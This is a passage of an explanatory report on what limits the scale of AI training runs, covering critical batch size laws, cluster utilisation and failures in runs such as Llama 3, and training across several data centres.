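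The cost shows up as extra training text. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express it as

D = D_min × (1 + b/b_crit)

where D_min is the least text that can bring the model to a given loss. At the critical batch size a run needs twice as much text as this minimum, and twice the minimum number of steps. At four times the critical size it needs five times as much text and still takes 1.25 times the minimum number of steps. However large the batch, some sequence of steps remains.

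The limit on very large runs depends on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had little evidence about this and relied mainly on a theoretical argument. As a model improves, it takes more text to detect the difference between its predictions and real language, so each training step can use more text. From this they inferred that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute.

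Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. For each batch size, they measured how loss fell with more text and calculated how much text was needed to reach the same loss. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens (the fitted exponent is 0.46), and model size made no difference. Under the Chinchilla rule, this means the critical size grows with roughly the fourth root of compute, which is faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues had found almost the same exponent, 0.47, in 2024 with a different training method. Zhang's group reported lower batch sizes because they defined the critical size as the point where a run needs 20% more text, rather than twice as much.

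An older experiment also fits this law. For the 85 billion tokens used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, the law predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. The developers of LAMB, a method for large-batch training, had used it to train BERT much faster, but saw no further gain when they doubled the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points in a training run. They defined it as the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. They took saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy on another two billion tokens with various batch sizes. For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens.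 They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a small initial batch that they doubled twice during training. It reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

Their results also cast doubt on the theory behind the original estimate. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than the critical size they measured, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. But because the critical size levelled off, a square-root law may not extrapolate to much longer runs. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two findings are compatible. The plateau may depend partly on their method, because they chose the 0.01 tolerance arbitrarily and a longer test might have given larger values.

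In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues studied a now common way of training in which the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, stays constant for most of the run. Early in training, larger batches needed more text to reach the same loss, as the older formula says they always should, but later they needed less. Part of this reversal may come from using the same learning rate for every batch size, since a rate that suits a large batch is often too high for a small one. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost identical losses for batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. This is consistent with Bergsma and colleagues' law, which gives a critical batch size of about 4 million tokens for this amount of text.

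Researchers have also measured the *optimal* batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text. Up to that size, a larger batch reduces the number of steps without raising the loss. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several laws for how the optimal batch size grows, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one that Li and colleagues found using nearly a million GPU-hours. The table shows each law's prediction for runs of 100 billion tokens and 260 trillion tokens, the second being the amount that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model with 13 trillion parameters.

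| Law | Growth with D tokens | Optimal batch at 100 billion tokens | Optimal batch at 260 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | D^0.383 | 1.0 million | 21 million |
| Schaipp | D^0.566 | 1.1 million | 96 million |
| Li and colleagues | D^0.571 | 1.1 million | 99 million |
| DeepSeek | D^0.688 | 3.2 million | 710 million |

The predictions differ by a factor of 3 for the smaller run and a factor of 34 for the larger one. The limit on efficient training depends on the square of the batch size, so a 34-fold difference in batch size changes the largest efficient run more than a thousandfold. The two middle laws agree closely, but Schaipp fitted his to Li and colleagues' data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. His fit to that data also implies that a perfect model could predict text with almost no error, which can't be right because language is partly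 unpredictable.

### Ways around the limits

Larger batches could raise the limit the most. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put DeepSeek's law into their simulator, the H100 limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which they considered rather optimistic. Epoch AI puts the limit at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP using Zhang and colleagues' law. Bergsma and colleagues measured nearly the same growth as that law, so 3 × 10^30 now has better support than the original 2 × 10^28. But it still requires the law to hold far outside the range that anyone has tested. Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of about 440 million tokens for a run of 260 trillion tokens, while their longest run had fewer than 0.6 trillion.

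A wider model with fewer layers would also help, because it shortens the first sequence and leaves larger matrices to divide. Halving the number of layers quadruples both limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that depth grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.27, a pattern they found in the Chinchilla models. They found little research on how much performance a shallower model loses, and nobody had tested whether the Chinchilla pattern was the best one.

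Developers can also train a smaller model on more text, which raises the critical batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter did better than models of 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with less time and arithmetic. This works when the time per step depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic. If latency were the bottleneck, training time would depend only on the number of steps and layers, and a developer who wanted to finish quickly would do better to train a large model on less text. This is called undertraining, and Epoch AI doesn't regard it as a plausible way past the latency wall because it uses arithmetic less efficiently.

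Faster links help much more when bandwidth and latency improve together. In the simulator, cutting all delays to a tenth raises the H100 limit fivefold, to 10^29 FLOP. Connecting every GPU in the cluster at NVLink speed raises it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that combination perhaps unrealistic. In their conclusion, they allow for a gain of no more than two orders of magnitude from better links.

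Bandwidth has improved since then. The simulated H100s had NVLink within groups of eight and about 100 GB/s each to the rest of the cluster, while NVIDIA's Rubin racks have 72 GPUs on NVLink and about four times as much bandwidth per GPU beyond the rack. But the newer chips also do arithmetic faster, and the comparison of the A100 and H100 shows that a faster chip can have a lower limit on the size of a training run. Latency is harder to improve, and Epoch AI notes that it had improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

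Finally, a run can last longer. Extending it from three months to six would quadruple both limits, and extending it to a year would raise them sixteenfold. In practice, runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods become outdated, and so would the finished model.

All of these estimates assume that the GPUs combine their gradients at every step, which low-communication methods such as DiLoCo avoid. Cost may also limit the size of a run before physics does. At September 2024 rental prices of about $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars.

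## Measured scaling inside single data centres

Supercomputers provide a long public record of how well large clusters use their hardware. Twice a year, the TOP500 project ranks the fastest supercomputers by how quickly each solves a very large set of equations. It also publishes scores for another test, on which most of these machines run at about a hundredth of that speed.

### Two tests of the same machines

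The ranking test is High Performance Linpack (HPL). Every unknown in its equations can affect every other, so the work is mostly multiplying large, full matrices, and a processor uses each number many times after fetching it. The other test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), resembles a simulation of heat flow, in which each point depends only on its neighbours. Nearly every entry in its matrix is zero, and a processor typically uses each remaining entry once before fetching the next. The processors must also repeatedly exchange results with their neighbours and add up totals across the whole machine.

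The table gives both results as shares of theoretical peak speed, calculated from the June 2026 figures in TOP500 (2026) and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). These figures are still current in the November edition because no machine in the top ten improved its performance, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second.

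| Supercomputer | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | HPL, share of peak | HPCG, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 80% | 0.80% |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 64% | 0.62% |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 66% | 0.68% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 51% | 0.28% |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 575 | 76% | 0.64% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 82% | 3.0% |

Most of the performance lost on HPCG is probably lost inside each chip rather than in the network. Each entry in the HPCG matrix takes up about 12 bytes, 8 for the number and 4 for its position, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it. An H100's memory supplies 3.35 TB/s, which is enough for about 0.56 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.8% of the chip's peak of 67 × 10^12 at the 64-bit precision these tests use. A single GPU with no network would therefore reach only a slightly higher percentage of its peak than El Capitan does.

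Fugaku reaches a higher share of its peak speed on HPCG because its chips have about six times as much memory bandwidth as an H100 relative to their arithmetic speed. El Capitan has five times Fugaku's peak speed but is only 9% faster on HPCG.

AI training is more like HPL because it uses large matrix multiplications, while producing text for a single user is more like HPCG. The same cluster can therefore look efficient or very inefficient depending on the job, even before accounting for the number of machines.

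### Systems slower than a single thread

A program can speed up greatly as machines are added and still be slow, if it was very slow on one machine. McSherry, Isard and Murray examined this problem in *Scalability! But at what COST?* (2015). They took published results for systems that analyse graphs (networks of linked items) on many processor cores. They then wrote simple programs that did the same tasks in a single thread, or one sequence of instructions, on one laptop core.

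One task was PageRank, which scores the items in a network by the links that point to them. The Twitter data contained 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion links. The single thread took 300 seconds for 20 rounds of scoring. Among the published systems, each using 128 cores, Spark took 857 seconds, Giraph 596, GraphX 419 and GraphLab 249. When McSherry and colleagues stored the links in an order that used the processor's cache better and kept the data in memory, their single thread took 110 seconds.

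"Scalability! But at what COST?" proposed a measure called COST, the "configuration that outperforms a single thread". For PageRank on the Twitter data, the Naiad system needed 16 cores to beat an improved single-threaded program, and GraphLab needed 512. GraphX didn't beat it in any published configuration. The gap was wider for finding groups of connected accounts. A single thread could use an algorithm that didn't fit the way these systems divide up work, and it finished in 15 seconds, while the fastest of the systems took 200 seconds on 128 cores.

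This comparison is somewhat harsh on the distributed systems, because the graphs were small enough for a laptop, while these systems can also handle data too large for one machine and recover when a machine fails. But it shows how much a speed-up depends on the baseline. McSherry and colleagues also plotted one program before and after a simple optimisation, and the slower version had the better speed-up. Wasted work is often easy to share among machines, so removing it leaves communication as a larger part of the total.

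MFU avoids this problem, because a program that wastes effort gets a lower MFU however well it scales.

### Training language models on up to 2,048 GPUs

The TOP500 provides little information about AI clusters, because most new hardware now goes to AI data centres that never appear in the ranking (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026). *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports a detailed public test of AI training. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained models of the Llama 2 design with 1 to 70 billion parameters on servers with eight GPUs each.

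The weak-scaling test trained a 7-billion-parameter model, with each GPU processing two examples of 4,096 tokens per step regardless of cluster size. From 128 to 2,048 H100s, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times the hardware did about 10 times the work. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because a GPU waiting for data uses almost as much power as a busy one. Each token therefore took about 50% more energy on the larger cluster.

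This is worse than Gustafson's law would suggest for a job that grows with the number of machines. The cause was how the GPUs shared the model. Fernandez and colleagues used *fully sharded data parallelism* (FSDP), a common way to save memory in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimiser data. Before computing a layer, a GPU has to collect the other slices of that layer's weights in an exchange called an all-gather. In the backward pass, a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each GPU with the total for its own slice.

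An all-gather and a reduce-scatter together move about as much data as one all-reduce, but they scaled much worse. NVIDIA's communication library could run an all-reduce as either a ring or a tree, but it could run the other two only as rings.

A rough calculation shows how start-up delays slow a large ring. The model has 32 layers, each with about 200 million parameters (400 megabytes). At 400 GB/s between servers, sending one layer's weights round the ring takes about a millisecond before start-up delays, however many servers there are. But a ring of 128 GPUs needs 127 rounds, and a ring of 2,048 needs 2,047. If each round has a start-up delay of 5 microseconds, the delays add 0.6 milliseconds in the small ring and 10 milliseconds in the large one. The forward pass through one layer takes about 8 milliseconds at an MFU of 40%, so a GPU in the small ring can collect the next layer's weights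 while it works on the current one, but a GPU in the large ring has to wait for them.

In the experiments, some waiting became unavoidable beyond 128 GPUs. Longer training examples reduced the waiting because they gave each GPU more arithmetic without adding to the exchanges, but changing their length also affects how the model learns. Bigger models didn't help, because they have more weights to exchange as well as more arithmetic. Utilisation fell as model size rose.

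#### A batch of fixed size

Strong scaling, where the batch stays the same size as machines are added, was harder still. Fernandez and colleagues kept the batch at 32 examples and went from 2 servers to 32, using the best way they could find to divide the work at each size. MFU fell from 40% to under 15%, so 16 times the hardware processed examples less than 6 times as fast. With 256 GPUs and 32 examples, eight GPUs have to share each example, so each GPU has very little to compute between exchanges of data.

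A batch of 32 examples is only about 131,000 tokens, far less than developers use for large models, so this test exaggerates the problem. In tests closer to the scale of a real training run, increasing the number of GPUs from 512 to 2,048 still reduced MFU by more than 30% for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so four times the hardware gave less than 2.8 times the throughput.

#### How splitting the model helped

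With FSDP on a large cluster, model parallelism proved useful even when a model fit into memory without it. Earlier studies had advised against it in such cases because it adds communication. If four GPUs share each layer by tensor parallelism, 2,048 GPUs form rings of 512 instead of one ring of 2,048, and each GPU has to collect only a quarter of the weights. The additional all-reduces stay on the fast NVLink connections inside a server. Splitting layers across more than eight GPUs sent these all-reduces over the slower network, and waiting times rose sharply.

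On 2,048 GPUs, tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 watts per GPU. With that gain, the 2,048-GPU run in the weak-scaling test would produce about 15 times the output of the 128-GPU run, close to the ideal of 16. The true efficiency is probably lower, since a better setup might also have made the 128-GPU run faster. Still, much of the 37% loss was avoidable, because it came from a particular way of dividing the work. The evidence that returns diminish even with good settings comes mostly from the fixed-batch tests.

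#### Faster chips, lower utilisation

Fernandez and colleagues also compared the H100 with the older A100, using the best settings for each. MFU was 60% on the A100 and 41% on the H100. The H100 does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast, but its links to other GPUs in the server are only 1.5 times as fast, and the links between servers are twice as fast. The MFU and arithmetic speeds imply that the H100 trained the model about 2.2 times as fast. These results support Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, in which the H100 reached its scaling limit earlier than the A100.

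Utilisation can rise rather than fall with a new GPU generation, as it did from the V100 to the A100, partly because the V100 lacked some of the optimised software.

### Slow machines and crowded links

These tests used InfiniBand networks, and the researchers left a comparison with Ethernet for later. The type and layout of the network can greatly affect scaling. *When Scaling Fails*, which measured 8 times the throughput with 16 times as many nodes, reports that the same model and software can scale very differently on different clusters.

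It attributes much of the loss to waiting for the slowest GPU at each exchange, an effect that becomes dominant beyond a few dozen nodes.

Congestion adds to the delays. Data-centre networks have several layers of switches, and the upper layers often have less capacity than all the servers below them could use at once. An exchange can overload a few shared links in these upper layers even when average traffic across the network is low, so engineers who check only the average can miss the problem. A GPU's position in its server also matters, because some GPUs have a less direct route to the network card.

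The proposed remedy is to add a short, limited delay to GPUs that reach an exchange early. This evens out arrival times and is meant to stop a few slow GPUs from repeatedly holding up the whole group, though it may slightly reduce throughput on a small cluster.

So another cluster of 2,048 GPUs could lose more or less than the 37% that Fernandez and colleagues measured.

### Runs on more than 10,000 GPUs

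AI companies have reported high efficiency on much larger clusters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100s. MFU was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. The batch stayed at 16 million tokens, so this was strong scaling, and doubling the number of GPUs gave 1.86 times the throughput.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported an even higher MFU in *MegaScale* (2024), by Jiang, Lin and colleagues. Its system reached 55% on 12,288 GPUs with a 175-billion-parameter model, compared with 41% for Megatron-LM, a widely used training system from NVIDIA. The GPUs were of the A100's generation, which explains some of the difference from Llama 3, given the gap between the A100 and H100 described above. ByteDance's engineers had also changed the model's design so that more of its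 operations could run at the same time.

Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth with 8-bit numbers on 32,000 GPUs at 390 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, according to its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). If the GPUs were H100s, that speed is 20% of their 8-bit peak but 39% of their 16-bit peak, the one normally used for MFU. A lower MFU at 8-bit precision therefore doesn't necessarily mean a slower run.

| Run | GPUs | MFU |
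|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, fixed small batch | 16 H100s | 40% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, fixed small batch | 256 H100s | under 15% |
| MegaScale | 12,288, A100 generation | 55% |
| Llama 3 | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 | 20% of 8-bit peak, or 39% of 16-bit peak, if H100s |

The way Meta's engineers divided the work helps explain why Llama 3 had a higher MFU on 16,384 GPUs than the small test model had on 256. They split each layer across the eight GPUs of a server and the stack of layers into 16 stages, so 128 GPUs held one copy of the model and the whole cluster held 128 copies. The exchanges of weights and gradients therefore ran in groups of 128 GPUs, which is about the size at which Fernandez and colleagues could still complete them while the GPUs were busy with arithmetic.

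In one step of Llama 3's training, each GPU also did about seven times as much arithmetic as a GPU in the weak-scaling test and over 100 times as much as one in the 256-GPU test with a fixed batch. It held only about 3 billion parameters, while every GPU in the weak-scaling test had to collect the weights for 7 billion.

The production runs therefore fit the experiments quite well. A large model, a large batch and careful use of model parallelism can keep more than 10,000 GPUs reasonably busy. A developer trying to train a small model quickly on the same cluster would have much less success.

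Published figures may also be too favourable, since companies choose which results to release. Avesani and colleagues note that reports on leading models often leave out how developers divided the work and what network they used, which makes a reported MFU hard to interpret.

There is less public evidence for clusters of 100,000 GPUs. Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a communication library for such clusters. The library shortened training steps for Llama 4 by up to 12% compared with another library. This comparison doesn't measure how much speed each GPU loses when a cluster grows from 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but it does show that even an experienced developer could still save a noticeable share of each step's time by improving communication.

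### Failures in long runs

MFU describes how fast a cluster runs while it is working. Some machines break down during a long run, and in ordinary training one failed GPU stops all the others. The usual protection is a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model and the optimiser's data. After a failure, engineers or software replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps completed since it was saved.

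Dubey and colleagues counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's training. Forty-seven were planned, for example to update software, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, mostly faults in GPUs and their memory. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed much manual work.

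One of ByteDance's MegaScale runs, on more than 10,000 GPUs, restarted over 100 times in several weeks, and software handled most of the faults automatically. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a later run on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its machine time over three months on useful training steps, a share known as *goodput*.

Individual servers fail infrequently. Llama 3's 419 interruptions amount to one per six years of running a single GPU, or 3.8 per thousand days of running an eight-GPU server. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, found rates of 6.5 and 2.3 per thousand server-days on two older Meta clusters. At these rates, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have a failure every 18 to 50 minutes.

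A simple formula shows what this would do to a training run. If saving a checkpoint stops training for a time c, and failures occur on average every M minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is roughly √(2cM). Saving more often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving less often means repeating more work after each failure. With this interval, and a time r to find the fault and restart, the share of time lost is about:

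√(2c/M) + r/M

Suppose a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and a restart takes 10 minutes. With a failure every three hours, as in Llama 3's training, the run loses about 10% of its time, which is close to what Meta reported. With a failure every 30 minutes, it would lose 44%. Shortening the restart to one minute would reduce this to 14%, so a very large cluster depends heavily on fast recovery. Meta's communication library helps by making job startup on about 96,000 GPUs up to 11 times faster.

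Another approach is to let the rest of the cluster continue when one part fails. Decoupled DiLoCo, a low-communication training method that works this way, has been tested with simulated failures.

### Minutes of testing and months of training

Fernandez and colleagues ran each test for 60 training steps and ignored the first 10, so that speeds could settle. With the model and batch they used for weak scaling, 60 steps take a minute or two. At the failure rate of Llama 3's training run, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs would have about one failure a day, so a test this short would almost never include one.

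Some smaller problems also take longer to appear. Llama 3's throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because the GPUs slowed slightly when the data centre was warmer. The 419 interruptions included six cases of silent data corruption, in which hardware produced wrong results without reporting an error.

We can estimate the combined effect from two other figures that Meta published. Training the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million GPU-hours, an average of about 340 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. That is 35% of peak, below the 38–43% that Meta reported for different stages of training. Failures and restarts probably account for most of the gap, although the GPU-hours may include some later training that isn't in the FLOP count.

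Short tests also measure how fast a cluster processes text, which is different from how fast a model learns. In the weak-scaling test, the batch grew with the cluster, from about 1 million tokens on 128 GPUs to nearly 17 million on 2,048. For the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of nearly 50 million tokens. By their formula, training with the larger batch would take about 30% more text than with the smaller one to reach the same loss. The larger cluster processed 10 times as much text per second, but it would have trained the model only seven to eight times as fast.

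## Training one model across several data centres

A developer that can't get enough electricity in one place can build several smaller data centres and train a single model across all of them. Epoch AI calculated that 23 sites in the eastern United States could share a training run 100 times larger than the largest at the time, and that sending data between sites would add about 5% to the training time. NVIDIA measured a similar slowdown, about 4%, in a much smaller run on two sites.

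### Travel time and transmission time

A message between sites has two delays. The travel time depends only on the length of the fibre, because the speed of light in glass is fixed. The transmission time is how long the sender needs to put all the data onto the link, and it equals the amount of data divided by the bandwidth.

A 1-megabyte message sent over a 1,000-kilometre link at 800 gigabits per second takes 0.01 milliseconds to transmit and another 5 milliseconds to travel the distance. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, have the same 5-millisecond travel time but take 20 seconds to transmit.

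### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI assumed a power supply of 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. It looked for gas plants that stand idle much of the year and picked 23, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Data centres beside these plants would together hold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. The choice of plants is illustrative, since their owners may not want to sell that much power.

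At an MFU of 30%, these GPUs could do 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites use ordinary data parallelism, and each site processes a share of the batch proportional to its computing power.

The batch size determines how often the sites must exchange gradients. Epoch AI used a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, its estimate of the critical batch size for this much text. Training then takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, each update has to take just under 5 seconds. If every GPU sits idle during the exchange, the exchange has to finish in about 250 milliseconds to add no more than 5% to the training time.

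Signal travel takes up little of this time. The sites run a ring all-reduce in both directions at once. The partial sums meet halfway and the totals go back out, so the signals cover the length of the ring once. At 5 microseconds per kilometre that takes 24 milliseconds, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond.

Transmission takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and each link has to carry nearly all of that in each direction. This takes 192 milliseconds with links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps). The total is about 216 milliseconds, which Epoch AI rounds to 220.

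Bandwidth therefore accounts for almost 90% of the delay. Doubling the bandwidth would save 96 milliseconds, while halving the length of the ring would save only 12. Travel would take as long as transmission only if the ring were about 38,000 kilometres long, nearly the circumference of the Earth.

#### The cost of the network

A 6 Pbps link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would cost little compared with the sites. Epoch AI estimates a total of $410 million, with $290 million for burying the fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks of GPUs another $150 billion.

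The true cost of the network is probably several times higher. The estimate doesn't list the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light, and each of the 64 channels on a fibre pair needs one at both ends. With 120 fibre pairs on each of 23 links, the network would need about 350,000 transceivers. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, put Microsoft's contracts with fibre companies at more than $10 billion. Even $10 billion is only about 4% of the cost of Epoch AI's sites and racks.

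*GeoPipe* (2025), which proposes a way to train over shared networks, calls dedicated high-bandwidth links impractical because they are expensive and would use their capacity inefficiently. That may be true for a university or a small company, but a developer that spends $240 billion on sites and GPUs has much more reason to pay for its own fibre.

#### The same run on an ordinary connection

A business internet connection with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds can exchange the gradients of a model with about 560 million parameters in one second. Exchanging the gradients of the 72-trillion-parameter model would take 32 hours per update, almost none of it due to the delay, and all 1.8 million updates would take about 6,600 years.

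Rented cloud computers can have even slower connections. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) reports measured bandwidths of 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second between cloud regions, with delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Some of Epoch AI's assumptions are cautious. The calculation assumes that GPUs are idle during the exchange, but in practice the gradients for the model's last layers are ready early, so the sites can start sending them while the backward pass continues. The bandwidth also no longer looks extreme, since Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between pairs of data-centre regions.

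An estimated travel time of 5 microseconds per kilometre may be too low. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, twice what that estimate would give. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delay.

The table shows the effect of changing one part of the calculation at a time, assuming, as Epoch AI did, that the GPUs are idle during an exchange.

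| Change | Travel time | Transmission time | Added to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 ms | 192 ms | 4.5 days |
| Travel takes twice as long, as NVIDIA measured | 50 ms | 192 ms | 5 days |
| Links of 16 Pbps | 24 ms | 72 ms | 2 days |
| Links of 48 Pbps | 24 ms | 24 ms | 1 day |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 24 ms | 192 ms | 79 days |
| Links of 10 gigabits per second | 100 ms | 32 hours | 6,600 years |

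#### Batch size

Unless links are very slow, batch size matters most. DeepSeek-v3's developers used batches of up to 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of the size Epoch AI assumed. With 63 million tokens per batch, each update would have to take 0.27 seconds, and an exchange that added only 5% would have to finish in 14 milliseconds. Signal travel alone takes 24 milliseconds, so no amount of bandwidth would be enough. The batch has to be at least 110 million tokens for travel time to stay within the 5% limit.

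The figure of 1.1 billion comes from extrapolating Bergsma and colleagues' law to more than 3,000 times as much text as they used in their longest run. The work inside each site depends on the same extrapolation. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP is above Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's original limit for efficient training, and only the larger batches raise that limit far enough. Epoch AI assumed that each site could coordinate its own GPUs. If large batches did not work, a single 10-gigawatt campus would also have difficulty with this run.

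#### Broken links and broken GPUs

The slowest link in a ring limits the speed of the whole ring. Epoch AI allowed for occasional corrupted data, which would add about a millisecond per exchange, but not for cut cables. One cut would turn the ring into a chain, which could still carry the sums if the software rerouted them. A second cut would split the sites into two groups.

GPU failures would be far more frequent. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that a 100,000-GPU job at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs must stop and restart together, recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

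They divided the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others keep training. The returning group copies the current model from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to that step, so it finishes the step with the same parameters as the rest. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. The researchers ran only one test at this scale, and they checked the effect on the model's quality with just 256 GPUs.

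Epoch AI's run would use 37 times as many GPUs. At the same failure rate per GPU, one would fail every 30 seconds, so a 3-minute stall after each failure would stop training altogether. A single campus of the same size would also have this problem, because the number of GPUs determines how often they fail, though distance makes repairs and rerouting more complicated.

#### Synchronising at every step

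Data centres can train one model together without exchanging gradients after every update. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, by letting the regions work more independently.

Developers can also use pipeline parallelism between sites, so that the links carry activations instead of gradients. *CrossPipe* argues that this is usually better than giving each site a full copy of the model. In its calculation for Llama 3's 405-billion-parameter model, the activations for one round of pieces of the batch, one from each copy of the model, contain about a twenty-fourth as many numbers as the gradients. A batch of 16 million tokens needs 16 such rounds, so the activations for a whole step contain about two-thirds as many numbers as the gradients, although their traffic is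 spread over the step.

However, each piece of the batch has to cross between sites in both directions, and with a standard schedule the GPUs may wait for data from another site many times in one step. CrossPipe reorders the work so that GPUs can compute during these waits, which cut training time by up to 34% compared with standard schedules that used the same memory.

### Training runs on several sites

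NVIDIA has made the clearest measurement of how much distance slows training. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in a single data centre in Chicago, then with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) fell from 51% to 49%, and the divided cluster kept over 96% of the original throughput.

NVIDIA's software kept frequent exchanges, such as those for tensor parallelism, inside each site. The sites exchanged gradients in three stages. First the GPUs at each site added up their own gradients, which left each GPU with one slice of the total. Then each GPU exchanged its slice with the other site, and finally the GPUs at each site shared the combined slices. The traffic between sites therefore depended on the size of the model rather than the number of GPUs. The software also cut the data into chunks and sent them while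 the GPUs were still computing, which hid most of the delay.

NVIDIA was testing its own product and didn't publish the batch size or the bandwidth between the sites. The test also used only two sites and less than a thousandth of the GPUs in Epoch AI's plan.

#### A simulation with a very different result

*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 8,192 GPUs across two sites. With H100s, training took about 26 times as long when the sites were 1,000 kilometres apart as when they were 300 metres apart. Exchanging data between the sites caused almost no delay below 10 kilometres, and the researchers recommend distances of 10 to 100 kilometres. In a smaller simulated cluster, doubling the bandwidth made almost no difference, so the bottleneck was the time data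 took to travel through the fibre.

The way the software sends its gradients probably explains much of the gap between this result and NVIDIA's. In the simulation, the sites synchronised each layer separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and a round trip over 1,000 kilometres takes 10 milliseconds. If the software waited for each layer's exchange to finish before starting the next, travel time would add about a second to each step. Starting all the exchanges without waiting would cut that to about 10 milliseconds. The simulated GPUs also ran at their theoretical peak speed, which left less computing time to overlap with the exchanges.

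The 26-fold slowdown is also doubtful because it conflicts with Papavasileiou and colleagues' statement that H100 clusters still finish each step sooner than A100 clusters. The simulated A100s slowed down only fourfold at 1,000 kilometres, so the H100s, which start out about three times as fast, would end up about half as fast. The researchers work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and their paper promotes hollow-core fibre as a way to reduce the delay. Their simulation shows how much a carelessly designed system might slow down, but NVIDIA's measurement is better evidence that a well-designed one can work over 1,000 kilometres.

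#### Google's Gemini models

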